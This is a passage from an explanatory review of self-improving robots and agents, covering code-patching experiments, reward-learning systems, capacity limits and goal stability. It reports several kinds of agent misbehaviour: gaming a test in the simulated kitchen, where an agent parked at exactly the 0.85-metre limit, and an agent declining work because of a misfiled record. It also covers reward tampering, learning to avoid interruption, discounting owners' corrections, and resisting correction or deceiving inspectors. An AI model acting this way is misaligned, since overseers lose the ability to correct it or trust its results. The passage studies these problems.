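So far this is mostly a plan. Xataka notes that Unitree has yet to prove how efficient the method is or how well its skills transfer to the real world. Unitree's founder thinks humanoids could clean rooms on request in 2027 but considers 2028 more realistic, according to Báo Mới's *Robot hình người sắp biết tự viết mã, tự cải thiện*. Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026) reports that he later acknowledged automated self-improvement has moved more slowly in robotics than in large AI models. Rehearsal also looks more like a way for a maker to develop robots faster than a way for a household robot to change itself.

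### Why people may prefer code to weights

The patch for the tapered cup is one line long, and a person reading it can see that it changes the height of the grip. Ordinary software tools can list every line of the robot's code that has changed since yesterday, keep all the earlier versions and restore any of them in seconds. Wu and colleagues count this as an advantage over retraining, because each revision addresses a particular failure through logic that people can inspect and build on.

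An edit to a neural network can be just as short but much harder to interpret. The language model that edited its own weights got its best result by raising a single setting, but nobody could tell from the edit which answers would change. Kumar adds that readable code also helps the agent, which could find the wrong sign only by comparing the formula with what the arm had done.

These advantages shrink as patches accumulate. Ten short rules for gripping cups may be easy to check one at a time, but two of them might apply to the same cup and give different grip heights. Restoring old code also leaves some effects of the new code in place. The robot may have saved memories while a bad patch was running, and if it also collected training data then, as the G1-D did, the patch may have affected the policy's weights.

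Code can also bypass a policy, as it did on the WidowX arm. If a maker has trained a home robot's policy to move slowly near people, that training won't affect a new routine that commands the arm directly.

### 123 rounds without a success

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a loop of this kind that ran for several weeks. Wang, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, had coding agents improve a simulated kitchen robot over 123 rounds. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents could rewrite the robot's skills and task programs and install outside models, but every code change had to pass physical tests in the simulator. People could repair the testing system but could not write code for the robot.

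The tests accepted 57 changes. The robot completed 486 attempts at the fridge task and failed every one.

The agents did make some discoveries. The condiments started out of the robot's view. Once the testing system reported this correctly, an agent asked for a model that could choose better viewpoints, found a bug in the planner it received and wrote a skill for looking around. That type of failure then disappeared. But later improvements did not lead to a finished task, for several reasons.

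The robot's vision models could find shelves but could not tell which was the top one. The agents could write code but could not change what the models could recognize, so they compensated by adding more and more geometric rules. The skill eventually grew to 3,056 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. On one problem with two recorded scenes, all 27 attempted repairs fixed the same scene and failed to fix the other. People could technically still read this code, but its readability was no longer of much use. A small vision-language model correctly picked out the top shelf in all four images that Wang tried. The agents considered such models only after a person suggested it, and the robot's code never called the ones they installed.

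Long tasks also hide improvements to their later steps. Suppose that a task has m steps and that a patch raises the success rate of step j by Δp_j. The success rate of the whole task then rises by

ΔS = π_j × Δp_j × (p_{j+1} × … × p_m)

where π_j is the chance that the robot reaches step j, and the last part is its chance of completing all the steps after that. From round 66 on, only 2.7% of attempts at the fridge task got through the first four steps. Making the fifth step 30 percentage points more reliable would therefore have raised overall success by 0.8 points at most. The agents also had little evidence about later steps, because only about 3 attempts in 100 reached the fifth. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 were to perception, where most attempts failed first. One patch to the grasp did win repeated comparisons in new scenes, but the robot's next 60 attempts at its various tasks all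 failed.

Some of the tests measured the wrong thing. For much of the run, one test counted an object as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. An agent wrote code that parked the robot at exactly that limit, and in 276 of the recorded successes the object was between 0.849 and 0.850 metres away. The arm could not reach the object in the grasps that followed. A more capable agent would probably have found the limit sooner.

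Errors in the system's memory also misled it. For much of the run, the software misfiled some requests for new models as failed code changes, so nobody acted on them. An agent later read that its request was on file and declined to work on the problem. People made 113 repairs to the testing system, about two for every change that the tests accepted, so the robot depended on people much more than the rule against human-written robot code suggests.

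This was a single run in one simulated kitchen, with no comparison group, and Wang does not claim that another agent would have failed too. ASPIRE and RoboArchitect did much better, though mostly on shorter tasks. They also evaluated a patch by how well the robot did on the whole task, while the kitchen tests could accept a patch for repairing one step. Evaluating the whole task is safer, but it gives an agent little information about how to improve when every attempt fails.

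### When memories and tools erode safety

The accepted changes in the kitchen were mostly useless, but such changes can also do harm. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that takes an agent in a harmful direction *misevolution*. They studied software agents and found that safety can degrade as an agent accumulates memories of past tasks. Agents that made and reused their own tools also introduced security weaknesses by accident.

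This could happen to the cup robot. Suppose it normally waits for people to move away from the table, and its memory records how quickly it finished after each meal. The fastest entries will come from days when it didn't wait. If its planner retrieves those entries as good examples, the robot may start reaching past people, although nobody has changed its code. A tool the robot makes for itself can go wrong in a similar way. A routine that opens the fingers quickly to release a plate works well over a dishwasher rack, but it could scald someone if the robot reused it to hand over hot coffee.

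The evidence for misevolution comes from software, and none of the robot experiments above measured whether safety declined as memories and skills accumulated. But the misfiled requests show that a robot's stored knowledge can become faulty. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that ASPIRE checks a skill only when it enters the library, so old skills can become outdated or misleading without anyone noticing.

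### Which edits to allow

Even a very small patch can affect safety. In one of RoboArchitect's simulated kitchens, a policy pushed a toaster-oven door too gently to close it. The agent's code scaled up the policy's commands until the door latched, which was the right fix for that door. On a real robot, the same multiplier could crush the fingers of a child holding the door.

The same failure can often be fixed in a harmless or a dangerous way. The robot that couldn't get to the radio learned to try another direction. Shrinking the margin that its planner keeps around furniture would probably also have fixed the error, and might have looked just as good in a test that scored only success with the radio. But the robot would then have passed closer to obstacles on every later journey, including people if the planner uses the same margin for them.

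| Edit | How far it reaches |
|---|---|
| Where to grip one kind of cup | Local |
| What order to clear the dishes in | Local |
| Which direction to approach from | Local, if the planner still checks for collisions |
| How the robot finds objects in its camera image | Local only if nothing that detects people uses the same code |
| How hard to push, or how fast to move | Safety |
| How much distance to keep from obstacles | Safety |
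| When to stop, wait or ask for help | Safety |

A service robot could reasonably make local edits by itself once they have passed a test. It should not make the safety edits without approval from someone responsible for the robot. The same division works for memories. A robot can record the best grip height for a mug, but it should not save a lesson that it can skip a check.

An edit is local only if nothing else depends on the code it changes, which can be hard to check. In Wang's kitchen, skills called other skills, so changing one could break another without warning. It therefore helps to put the most important limits where the agent cannot rewrite them. Kumar's system caps every movement command from the new controller and commands no movement if the controller crashes. ASPIRE's agents can use only a fixed set of commands for vision, planning and movement. Such limits help but don't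 prevent all harm, because even a slow movement can spill coffee on someone.

A robot that isn't allowed to change a limit should still be able to object to it. The agents in the kitchen complained 34 times that the description of the robot's controls was incomplete. They were right, because it left out the torso lift that would have let the robot reach the top shelf.

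## Changing how the robot learns and what it is rewarded for

In the simulated kitchen where 57 accepted patches never led to a finished task, much of the trouble was in the robot's *learning procedure* rather than its skills. The learning procedure collects experience, proposes changes and decides which to keep. One test rewarded the wrong distance, most of the accepted repairs were to perception, and only people could correct the tests. A robot that could correct such faults itself would be improving how it learns.

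Luo and colleagues divide a learning procedure into four choices. For the robot that clears tables, these are which cups to practise on, how to judge whether a grasp worked, which attempts to train on, and how to turn those attempts into new weights. Let L be the robot before training, P(L) the same robot after procedure P has trained it, and J its score on a common test. A new procedure P′ is better than P if

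J(P′(L)) > J(P(L))

Both procedures must start with the same robot and get the same number of trials. Otherwise, a mediocre procedure may seem better than it is because its robot already held mugs well and so learned to hold wet glass quickly.

A few comparisons of this kind exist on real robots, each testing a single part of the procedure. The RLER system retrains its *reward model*, a network that estimates whether an attempt succeeded, as the policy improves. On two tasks with a real arm, success rose over two rounds from 64% to 84% and from 60% to 86%, which was 8 to 12 percentage points better than with a fixed reward model. A reward model trained on clumsy early attempts probably misses the subtler mistakes of a better policy.

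Another system, RoboCoach, changes what the robot practises. It uses a world model to predict which steps the robot will fail to finish in time, then requests human demonstrations of those steps. One arm reached 75.0% success this way, compared with 30.0% for a version that spread the same number of demonstrations evenly and trained a single add-on module.

Zhou and colleagues use a stricter definition of a change to the learning procedure. They require a lasting change to something like the training objective, the update rule or the choice of practice tasks. RLER's retraining would not count, because the rule for retraining never changes. This distinction matters for oversight because a maker can inspect a fixed retraining rule before selling the robot, but not a rule that the robot writes after the sale.

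### Agents that write rewards and training code

Ma and colleagues published an early system that rewrites part of a learning procedure, Eureka, in 2024. It gives a language model the job of writing the reward function:

1. The language model writes candidate reward functions as code.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy in simulation with each candidate.
3. A fitness function, which the researchers supply, scores how well each policy does the task.
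4. The language model reads these scores, along with statistics on each term of the reward, and writes new candidates.

Suppose the cup robot's reward has one term for lifting and another for gentleness. If the training statistics show that the gentleness term barely changed, the language model would give it more weight.

Ma and colleagues ran Eureka separately on each of 29 tasks. Its successor, DrEureka, also chose how widely to vary the physical conditions in simulation. Its policies worked without further training on a real four-legged robot and real hardware for dexterous manipulation.

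Newer systems do the same job with fewer tokens or a higher success rate. CARD first checks whether a candidate reward ranks recorded successes above recorded failures, and skips the training if it doesn't. It uses about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. HARBOR, in which agents run the whole training process, stacked three cubes in 88.5% of simulated attempts. Eureka never succeeded with the same language model and the same amount of time.

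Eureka's search method never changed, and its results depended on the researchers' fitness function. If that function had not penalized cracked cups, more rounds of search could have produced rewards that led a robot to crack more cups.

*ENPIRE* (Luo et al., 2026) describes a similar loop on real robots, in which coding agents reset the scene, run a policy, verify the outcome and refine the policy. People first guide the agents in building programs for safety, resetting and verification, which the agents cannot modify once the search begins. The agents can then rewrite the training code or the policy's code, run trials, watch the recordings and decide which ideas to keep.

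Adding robots made the search faster:

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into place) | About 5 hours | About 2 hours |
| Inserting a pin | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes |

Using eight robots also made the search less efficient. They used 16 robot-hours in two hours, more than three times what one robot needed for the same task. Each robot spent more of its time idle, and with eight agents, token use had grown faster than the number of agents. A household with one robot would get the slower single-robot times at best, and would need a way to put the cups back after every attempt.

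After the pin task, the agents wrote a summary of what they had learned. The researchers removed the earlier logs and policies and added the summary to the instructions for a related task, which was to insert a graphics processor. The summary may have improved the second search, but Luo and colleagues point out that there was no matching search without it.

### Six levels of self-improvement

Zhou and colleagues grade robots from L0 to L5 by whether they change only their behaviour or also their learning procedure, and by whether the improvement extends beyond the task they practised.

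ReWiND fine-tunes a trained policy on a new variation of a task, and its tests cover only that variation. In AdaRSI, which runs in simulation, an agent records which steps of some pilot tasks benefited from training and how much data those steps needed, then uses these notes on later tasks.

| Level | What the robot changes by itself | Where the gain appears | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or only with people correcting or labelling | Not applicable | RECAP, the method behind the espresso-making robot |
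| L1 | Its models or control software | The same task | ReWiND |
| L2 | Its learning procedure as well | The same task | Eureka, ENPIRE |
| L3 | Its models or control software | Other tasks | ASPIRE, with its library of repairs |
| L4 | Its learning procedure as well | Other tasks | Possibly AdaRSI |
| L5 | As L4, and each new procedure teaches better than the last | Other tasks, on an independent test | None |

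The examples from L1 to L4 come from applying the paper's criteria to each system. AdaRSI is the least certain example. It raised success on new combinations of kitchen tasks from 4.6% to 13.8%, but nobody has separated the effect of its notes from that of its other changes.

Two tasks count as different only if they need different sequences of skills. Picking up a cup from a table and picking one up from the top of a cabinet are the same task, but taking a cup out of a closed cabinet is a new one because the robot must open the door first. A robot could therefore learn to grasp cups in many positions without rising above L2.

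L5 requires *recursive gain*, which means that each new learning procedure must produce a better robot than its predecessor does when both start with the same robot, experience and budget. This must hold across tasks. A rising success rate isn't enough to show this, because it may come from extra data or a stronger starting policy. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the robot systems they surveyed has demonstrated recursive gain.

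The levels do not rank robots by desirability. A family may want nothing more than an L1 robot that learns to hold their mugs, and an L4 robot could become very good at learning the wrong things.

### From proofs to tests

The idea of recursive self-improvement is much older than these robots. I. J. Good speculated in 1966 about machines that design better machines. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its *utility*, a number measuring how well it meets its goals.

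A cup robot could rarely meet that standard. To prove that a new grip will drop fewer cups, it would need an accurate mathematical description of wet glass, worn finger pads and the people who leave cups at the edge of the table. If that description were wrong, the proof could lead the robot to adopt a bad grip.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system whose agents modify their own code, tests changes instead of requiring proof that they help. It keeps an archive of earlier variants. In one experiment, the gains soon tapered off when the original agent made all the changes, but continued when the improved agents changed themselves.

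HyperAgents also lets the part that edits the agent, called the *meta agent*, edit itself. One of its tasks is to design rewards, as Eureka did, for a simulated four-legged robot, and its score there rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Luo and colleagues report that it reached only 0.213 over the same number of rounds when the meta agent stayed fixed (both results are medians of five runs), so about half of the gain depended on letting the meta agent change. Agents improved this way were also better at improving an agent for an unrelated job, grading Olympiad-level mathematics, even with their meta agents frozen.

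An agent's skill at a task is a poor guide to its skill at improving itself. In tests of another descendant, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an agent's own score had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.44 with the performance of the modified versions descended from it. If the same is true of robots, the version that drops the fewest cups today may not be the best one to build on.

Tests also help only if the system can run enough of them. The program VERSE revises its own prompts and tools as well as those of a coding agent. Without tests that ran the code, its self-revisions never beat the starting version. With them, it solved 41.05% of new problems, slightly more than the 39.20% solved when the reviser couldn't change itself. A coding system can run such tests in bulk, but a robot has to pick up another cup for each one.

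### A test that isolates the cause

Luo and colleagues distinguish the learning procedure from the *improver*, which revises it. In Eureka, for example, the reward function is part of the learning procedure, and the language model that rewrites it is the improver. They count an improvement as recursive if the improver gets better because of what it learned from earlier repairs.

Suppose the cup robot's improver has fixed many faulty rewards and kept notes on why each repair worked. Call it I₀ without those notes and I₁ with them. Both receive the same new failures F, and each writes a learning procedure. Two identical robots then train, one with each procedure. The notes have made the improver better if

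J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F))

The second requirement is that the improver can use those notes to improve itself. I₁ revises itself twice, once with its notes, giving I₂, and once without them, giving I₂′. The revision made with the notes must then beat both the improver it came from and the revision made without them:

J(I₂(F)) > max{ J(I₁(F)), J(I₂′(F)) }

The comparison with I₁ rules out a revision that changes nothing, and the one with I₂′ rules out a gain that the improver could have made without its experience. Each repetition of the full test requires training at least four robots, or one robot four times from the same starting point.

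No physical robot has passed either half of the test. HARBOR comes closest to passing the first half, but only in simulation. Using lessons from earlier runs, it redesigned a reward for stacking cubes in 30 minutes instead of 4 hours. However, the earlier runs were on the same task, and there was no comparison run without the lessons. PhysEvo lets an agent revise both a robot's skills and the tools it uses to diagnose the robot's failures. It succeeded in 21 of 25 trials on a real arm. Nobody has run it with the diagnostic tools left unchanged, so the gain may have come entirely from better skills.

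The two reviews therefore agree that recursive gain in robots is unproven, although they define it differently. It may still be possible. HyperAgents shows that the fixed-improver comparison is practical when trials are easy to run, and several robot systems already have the parts they would need. For someone buying a household robot, an editable learning procedure adds visible ways for the robot to go wrong, and its benefits are still mostly speculative.

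### Too many possible models for the evidence

A learning procedure that can keep expanding what the robot is able to learn also runs into overfitting. If a family of models is flexible enough, some model in it will fit almost any set of trials, including the chance variation in them.

Statisticians measure this flexibility, or *capacity*, in several ways. The *VC dimension* d is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the robot predicts that its usual grip will hold if a cup is narrower than some threshold. For one cup, it can choose a threshold that gives either answer. For two cups of different widths, no threshold can predict that the grip will slip on the narrow one and hold on the wide one, so d = 1. More complicated rules can fit more patterns and have a higher d.

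Ignoring constants, the gap between a model's error on n trials and its true error is at most about

√(d/n)

With 1,000 trials and d = 10, the gap is about 0.1, so a model that failed in 5% of the trials should fail in no more than roughly 15% of future ones. With d = 1,000, the gap is 1, which makes the guarantee useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) apply this reasoning to agents that change themselves in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They consider the set of all models that an agent could reach under its own rules for accepting changes. They prove that learning guarantees that hold whatever the data look like remain valid if and only if the capacity of this set stays below some fixed limit.

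Each step towards losing the guarantee can look sensible. In one of their examples, an agent fits data with a polynomial and may raise its degree by one whenever this increases its utility. A higher degree always fits the existing data at least as well. If the agent rewards itself for that fit and nothing limits the degree, its capacity can grow forever. The ever-longer skill in the simulated kitchen may reflect a similar problem.

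Limiting each version separately doesn't solve the problem. A family that contains only one model has no flexibility, but a robot that can choose among all such families after seeing the data can fit anything.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it passes two checks. The new model must belong to a pool with a capacity limit set in advance. Its error on separate test data must also be lower than the old model's by more than 2ε + τ, where ε is the gap above and τ is an extra margin. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ.

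This rule would be very slow in a kitchen. With d = 10 and 1,000 test cups, 2ε is about 0.2. A robot that drops 10% of its cups can't lower that rate by 20 percentage points, so the rule would reject every improvement. Even with no extra margin, accepting a fall from 10% to 5% would require about 16,000 test cups, or almost a year and a half of testing at thirty cups a day.

An ordinary comparison of two grips needs only a little over 400 cups per grip to detect the same fall. It needs fewer cups because both grips are chosen before the test, while the guarantee has to cover every model the robot might pick after looking at the results. A robot therefore needs far fewer cups if it uses new ones for each comparison and doesn't make too many comparisons.

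### What the capacity theorem leaves open

A robot that loses the guarantee may still learn well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often perform far better on new data than these worst-case bounds predict. A policy with billions of weights would have far too much capacity for any household's trials to support the guarantee, even if it never modified itself. An owner therefore can't use the theorem to predict which robot will fail.

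Keeping capacity low wouldn't give a real robot the guarantee either, because the proof assumes independent trials in a world that stays the same. A real robot's finger pads wear down, and a new grip changes which situations it gets into. The theorem also doesn't show that self-modifying agents tend to expand their capacity without limit, because the paper's result on runaway growth assumes an agent that gets a bonus for capacity itself.

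The theorem also does not cover whether the robot is learning the right thing. The practical lesson is only that the more freely a robot can choose among possible changes, the more evidence it needs before relying on the one it picks.

The same three researchers raise a different concern in a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026). They argue that an agent could keep performing well while becoming harder to correct. For example, the cup robot might learn both from a reward for clearing tables quickly and from its owner, who keeps telling it to slow down near a toddler. Each correction reduces its reward. If the robot can adjust how much it learns from each source, and keeps the adjustments that raise its reward, it may end up giving its owner's corrections almost no weight.

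An ordinary test of table clearing would not reveal this. The robot might also pass a test of its behaviour near the toddler, which it learned earlier, and then fail to learn how to behave around a dog when the owner buys one. The argument is mostly theoretical, but it gives a good reason to prevent the robot from changing how much weight it gives to human corrections.

### When the reward is wrong

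A robot can earn a high reward without doing what its owner wants. Luo and colleagues separate several causes, which need different remedies.

| Cause | What it could look like in the cup robot |
|---|---|
| The reward describes the wrong goal | It gives a point for every cup off the table, whole or cracked |
| The measurement is mistaken | The camera misses a crack, so a damaged cup counts as intact |
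| The robot exploits a gap in the reward | It lifts the same cup again and again to collect more points |
| The robot changes the process that produces the reward | It turns the camera away from the crack, or edits the program that looks for cracks |

The last case is *reward tampering*. Luo and colleagues draw on 2021 work by Everitt and colleagues that distinguishes changing the reward function from changing its inputs. If the reward is r = R(x), where x is what the sensors report, a robot can raise r by rewriting R or by altering x. For example, it changes R if it edits the crack-detecting program to always return 1, and it changes x if it hides the crack from the camera.

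A maker can stop a robot from rewriting its reward function R by storing R where the robot can't write to it. Protecting x is much harder, because the robot has to move its camera and handle cups to do its job. A camera mounted on the kitchen wall would help, although the robot could still block its view.

The robot can learn to cheat without intending to. Suppose it sometimes happens to turn its head away just after grasping a cup. If its detector counts a cup that is out of view as safe, these attempts will score slightly better, and reinforcement learning will make the head turn more common.

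Changes to R and x can also be improvements. A robot makes its reward more accurate when it moves its camera to see a cup more clearly, or adds a force reading to detect squeezing. These changes differ from tampering because the score afterwards gives more information about the state of the cup, not less.

### A success check that was wrong 91% of the time

Ordinary measurement errors can do a lot of damage if the robot saves them. In SEAR, a simulated system that Luo and colleagues describe, agents explore by themselves and keep what they learn. During one run, an agent saved a program for checking whether an attempt had succeeded. The program later marked 699 attempts as successful, but about 636 of them (91%) had failed.

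That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%. Two similar runs without the saved check reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Three runs are too few to show how much of the difference the check caused, but a robot that trained on those 699 attempts would mostly have been learning to repeat its mistakes.

The agent had written a bad test and then relied on it, but it had not tampered with anything that worked. This kind of mistake may be a more common danger for household robots than deliberate cheating, because any robot that writes its own checks can make it.

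Judges trained on too few failures are especially unreliable. In an experiment with a real robot arm, researchers trained a world model on successful attempts and then used it to judge failed ones. By one measure, it rated 90% of the failures as successes. Training it on failures as well reduced this to 33%, though a robot using this judge would still accept those failures as successes.

Human help can also corrupt a reward. If a cup starts to slip from the robot's grip and the owner catches it and puts it in the dishwasher, the table is clean and the cup is intact, so a simple reward would give the robot credit for the grasp that slipped. A system called TORL-VLA avoids this in real-robot experiments by giving the policy no credit for success that comes after a person takes over. Interruptions cause a related problem, because a robot rewarded only for finishing may learn to avoid being stopped,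 for example by clearing tables when nobody is in the room. Some learning algorithms don't have this bias, and Luo and colleagues note that others can be modified to remove it.

### Which parts of learning to open up

The case for letting a robot adjust its own practice is fairly strong. Practising with wet glass instead of plastic tumblers, for example, is an obvious improvement. As long as the robot stays within limits on force, speed and what it may practise with, a bad choice will mostly waste time and cause wear. The same goes for small changes to how strongly it learns from each attempt.

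Changes to the reward function need much more caution, since one mistake can affect everything the robot learns afterwards. A robot could usefully propose them, since it may be the first to notice that its reward ignores cracks. But it should not adopt a new reward just because its scores have gone up, since a broken reward can raise them too. The decision needs evidence about real cups from a separate judge, and the robot should not be able to change either that judge or the program that decides which changes to keep.

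Some changes to the reward depend on what the household wants, so testing can't settle them. If a family replaces its wine glasses with plastic cups, it may well prefer a robot that works faster and drops a few more of them. The robot can measure how much time this would save, but it should ask the family before treating dropped cups as acceptable.

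## Changing sub-goals and final goals

A robot that begins to accept a few broken cups in exchange for speed has slightly changed its goal. How far it could go in this direction depends on how much control it has over its goals. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish several levels, which might look like this in a household robot:

| Level | What the robot decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing an assigned goal | How to reach it | It finds a quicker way to clear the table |
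| Choosing sub-goals | How to divide the task, and which skills to build for it | It masters the dishwasher door before it tries to carry plates |
| Open-ended learning | What to learn next, whatever the task | It spends an idle afternoon finding out how drawers and lids work |
| Setting final goals | What it is for | It gives up housework to watch birds |

A robot with an assigned goal can still learn a great deal, but a developer or user defines what counts as success. A robot that chooses its own sub-goals also decides how to break up the task. Its designers give it general heuristics instead of rules for each step, so they may not know in advance which goals it will set itself.

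An open-ended learner has no particular task to solve, but it has still been assigned a final goal, which is to learn as much as possible. Van Lier and colleagues think most robots need far less freedom than this, since developers usually build a robot for a specific purpose. They do not address the possibility that a robot might replace the objectives people give it. Work on that possibility is mostly philosophy and mathematics, with no experiments on household robots.

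### How curiosity produces new goals

Open-ended learners often rely on *intrinsic motivation*, a reward that the robot generates from its own learning and not from the outcome of a task. The signal may measure novelty, surprise or improvement in a skill. A system that uses improvement might work like this:

1. While exploring, the robot notices a change it has caused, such as an open drawer, and saves it as a possible goal.
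2. It tries to bring about each saved goal and records how often it succeeds.
3. It practises the goal on which it is improving fastest.
4. When the improvement slows, it moves on to another goal. Its practice has usually caused new changes by then, and these join the list.

A simple measure of improvement on a goal g is

progress(g) = success rate in the last 20 attempts − success rate in the 20 before

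Suppose the robot's success rate has stayed at 95% for lifting a cup, risen from 30% to 55% for opening a drawer, and stayed at zero for folding a fitted sheet. The robot practises with the drawer, because it has little left to learn about the cup and the sheet is still too hard. Once it can open the drawer reliably, it may find the cutlery inside, which gives it new things to try.

The choice of signal matters. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give a formula for an agent that seeks surprise:

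u(h) = 1 − ρ(h)

Here h is the agent's history and ρ(h) is the probability the agent assigns to it, so unlikely events score highly. But television static stays unpredictable however long a robot watches it. A robot that seeks surprise might never leave the screen, while one that seeks improvement would soon stop making progress there and go elsewhere.

Curiosity is most useful when people give vague instructions. Someone who asks a robot to "get the living room ready for guests" doesn't mention chairs, lamps or windows. A robot that has already found out that the chairs unfold and the lamps dim has more ways to respond than one that has practised only clearing tables. Van Lier and colleagues expect this kind of learning to help when tasks are underspecified or surroundings are unfamiliar or changing. However, nobody can fully predict what the robot will learn. It may experiment with something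 dangerous, such as the knobs on a gas hob, because they are new to it and turning them produces interesting changes.

### Harmful sub-goals for a harmless purpose

In *What if*, Rolf and Crook describe another way for a robot to form goals. The robot learns which situations tend to be good, judged by its owner's approval and happiness as well as its own needs. It then extrapolates to situations it has never experienced and adopts the one with the highest predicted value as a goal. A household robot that has run out of chores might predict that a cake would make its owner happy, and so start baking one.

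The extrapolation can easily go wrong. The robot might use ingredients that the owner was saving, or bake something a visitor is allergic to. If the owner complains about a neighbour's barking dog, the robot might injure or kill the dog while trying to silence it. A robot that has only ever worked inside one home, where it is allowed to pick up anything its owner asks for, may have no concept of other people's property. If its owner sends it to fetch cash from a machine and the machine doesn't work, it might steal the money instead.

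In each case the robot's final goal, a happy owner, stays the same. A designer who checks that a robot's final goal is harmless therefore learns little about the sub-goals it will choose. Rolf and Crook doubt that designers could write ethical rules for every new situation, and suggest having robots learn from people's reactions which behaviour is acceptable. They admit that such robots could pick up human failings. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, ordinary people followed instructions to do things they would normally have thought wrong, and a robot that sought approval might do the same. Rolf and Crook do not argue that anyone should build robots like this.

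### Why an agent would protect its final goal

The best-known argument about final goals comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). It concerns agents that act to maximise a *utility function*, which represents their goals mathematically by assigning a number to each possible history. Suppose an agent with utility function U could replace it with a different one. Its later actions would then serve the new function, but the agent must use U to decide whether to switch, and a future spent pursuing something else will usually score lower on U. A capable agent will therefore tend to keep U and to protect it from changes by other people.

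In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro illustrates this with a robot that values winning at chess. If someone tried to make it value draughts as well, it would resist, because the change would make it play less chess. Another example, from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist could give it the goal of burning books, it would destroy the ones it used to protect.

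Omohundro allows for a few exceptions. An agent might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use if the function took up a lot of memory. Someone could also design an agent whose goal was to have a different goal, though this would be odd. And an agent might change its goals to strengthen its position in a conflict or negotiation.

These claims describe tendencies and do not require the agent to feel anything. *Instrumental succession* notes that some critics object to Omohundro's words "drive", "want" and "try" because they suggest human motives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the argument in terms of instrumental values, which help an agent reach a wide range of final goals. The argument applies only to agents that can foresee what a change of goal would do, so it does not cover a robot that only copies demonstrated movements.

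### Three ways to value a change of goal

Everitt and colleagues expressed Omohundro's argument mathematically and found that it holds for only one of three plausible designs. In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and chooses its utility function for the next step, which can be the same as its current one.

The three designs calculate the value of an action in different ways:

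| Agent | Value of an action at step k |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[ u_{k+1}(h_k) + γ V(h_k, π) ] |
| Ignorant | E[ u_t(h_k) + γ V(h_k, π) ] |
| Realistic | E[ u_t(h_k) + γ V(h_k, π_{k+1}) ] |

The agent decides at step t, and k is that step or any later one it considers. E is the expected value, and h_k is everything that has happened by the end of step k. The agent has the function u_t when it decides and will have u_{k+1} after the action. Its current policy is π, and its policy after the action is π_{k+1}. V is the value of all the steps after k, which the agent works out by the same rule. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less.

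The hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have then. The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goals but assumes that its behaviour won't change, even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present goals, but it correctly predicts that modifying itself will change its behaviour.

### Eight clean rooms or a perfect score

Suppose a robot values clean rooms and can clean eight a day. It could instead give itself a utility function that reports ten clean rooms every day, whatever the state of the house, and would then clean none.

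Utilities in the model run from 0 to 1, so dividing by ten gives 0.8 for a real day's work and 1 for a day of false reports. If γ is 0.95, a utility of c every day forever is worth c / (1 − 0.95), or 20c. A change made today affects the robot's behaviour from tomorrow, so the robot cleans eight rooms today whether or not it makes the change.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | What it does |
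|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 1 × 20 = 20 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic robot switches to a new utility function because it judges the results of switching by the new function. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can never do better than to adopt a function that gives every outcome the highest score. The robot's behavior after that depends on details outside their model. It may not care whether anyone turns it off. In the worst case, it would act only to survive and to stop people from restoring its old goal, since shutdown or restoration would end its perfect scores.

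The ignorant robot counts actual rooms but calculates as if it would clean eight of them tomorrow either way. It therefore rates the two options equally, and something trivial could decide between them, such as the order in which its software lists them. Everitt and colleagues prove that an ignorant agent is always indifferent in this way, so it may damage itself by accident. They expect this flaw in agents whose designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world.

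The realistic robot foresees that switching would lead to an empty diary and a dirty house. It judges that outcome by the number of clean rooms, so its only gain from switching is today's 0.8. Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent of this type is perfectly rational, every later version of it will do as well by the original utility function as the first version would have done. Such an agent can still accept useful changes, such as code that plans the same route in less time. Designers therefore don't have to penalise self-modification as such.

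The theorem assumes that the agent knows which actions will modify it and how. Its guarantee covers only the utility function, so a realistic robot might still falsify the function's inputs, which is one form of reward tampering. The theorem also does not apply to most learning in today's robots, because in this model a robot that retrains itself by a fixed rule has a single policy throughout. The rule already determines how the robot will act after any experience.

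### Protecting a mistaken goal

The realistic agent is the safest of the three only if its goal is right. Suppose a maker tells a tidying robot to keep objects off the floor, and the robot starts to throw away toys. The maker then wants to give it the better goal of putting things where they belong. The robot predicts that the new goal will leave more objects on the floor for longer, so by its present goal the correction is a mistake.

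Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that such an agent has reason to resist even if it fully understands that its designers meant something else. It might also deceive them. A robot that knew the maker was watching could put the toys away neatly until the inspection ended. Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with correction, which includes at least four things:

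- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive the people in charge.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports them.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates other agents.

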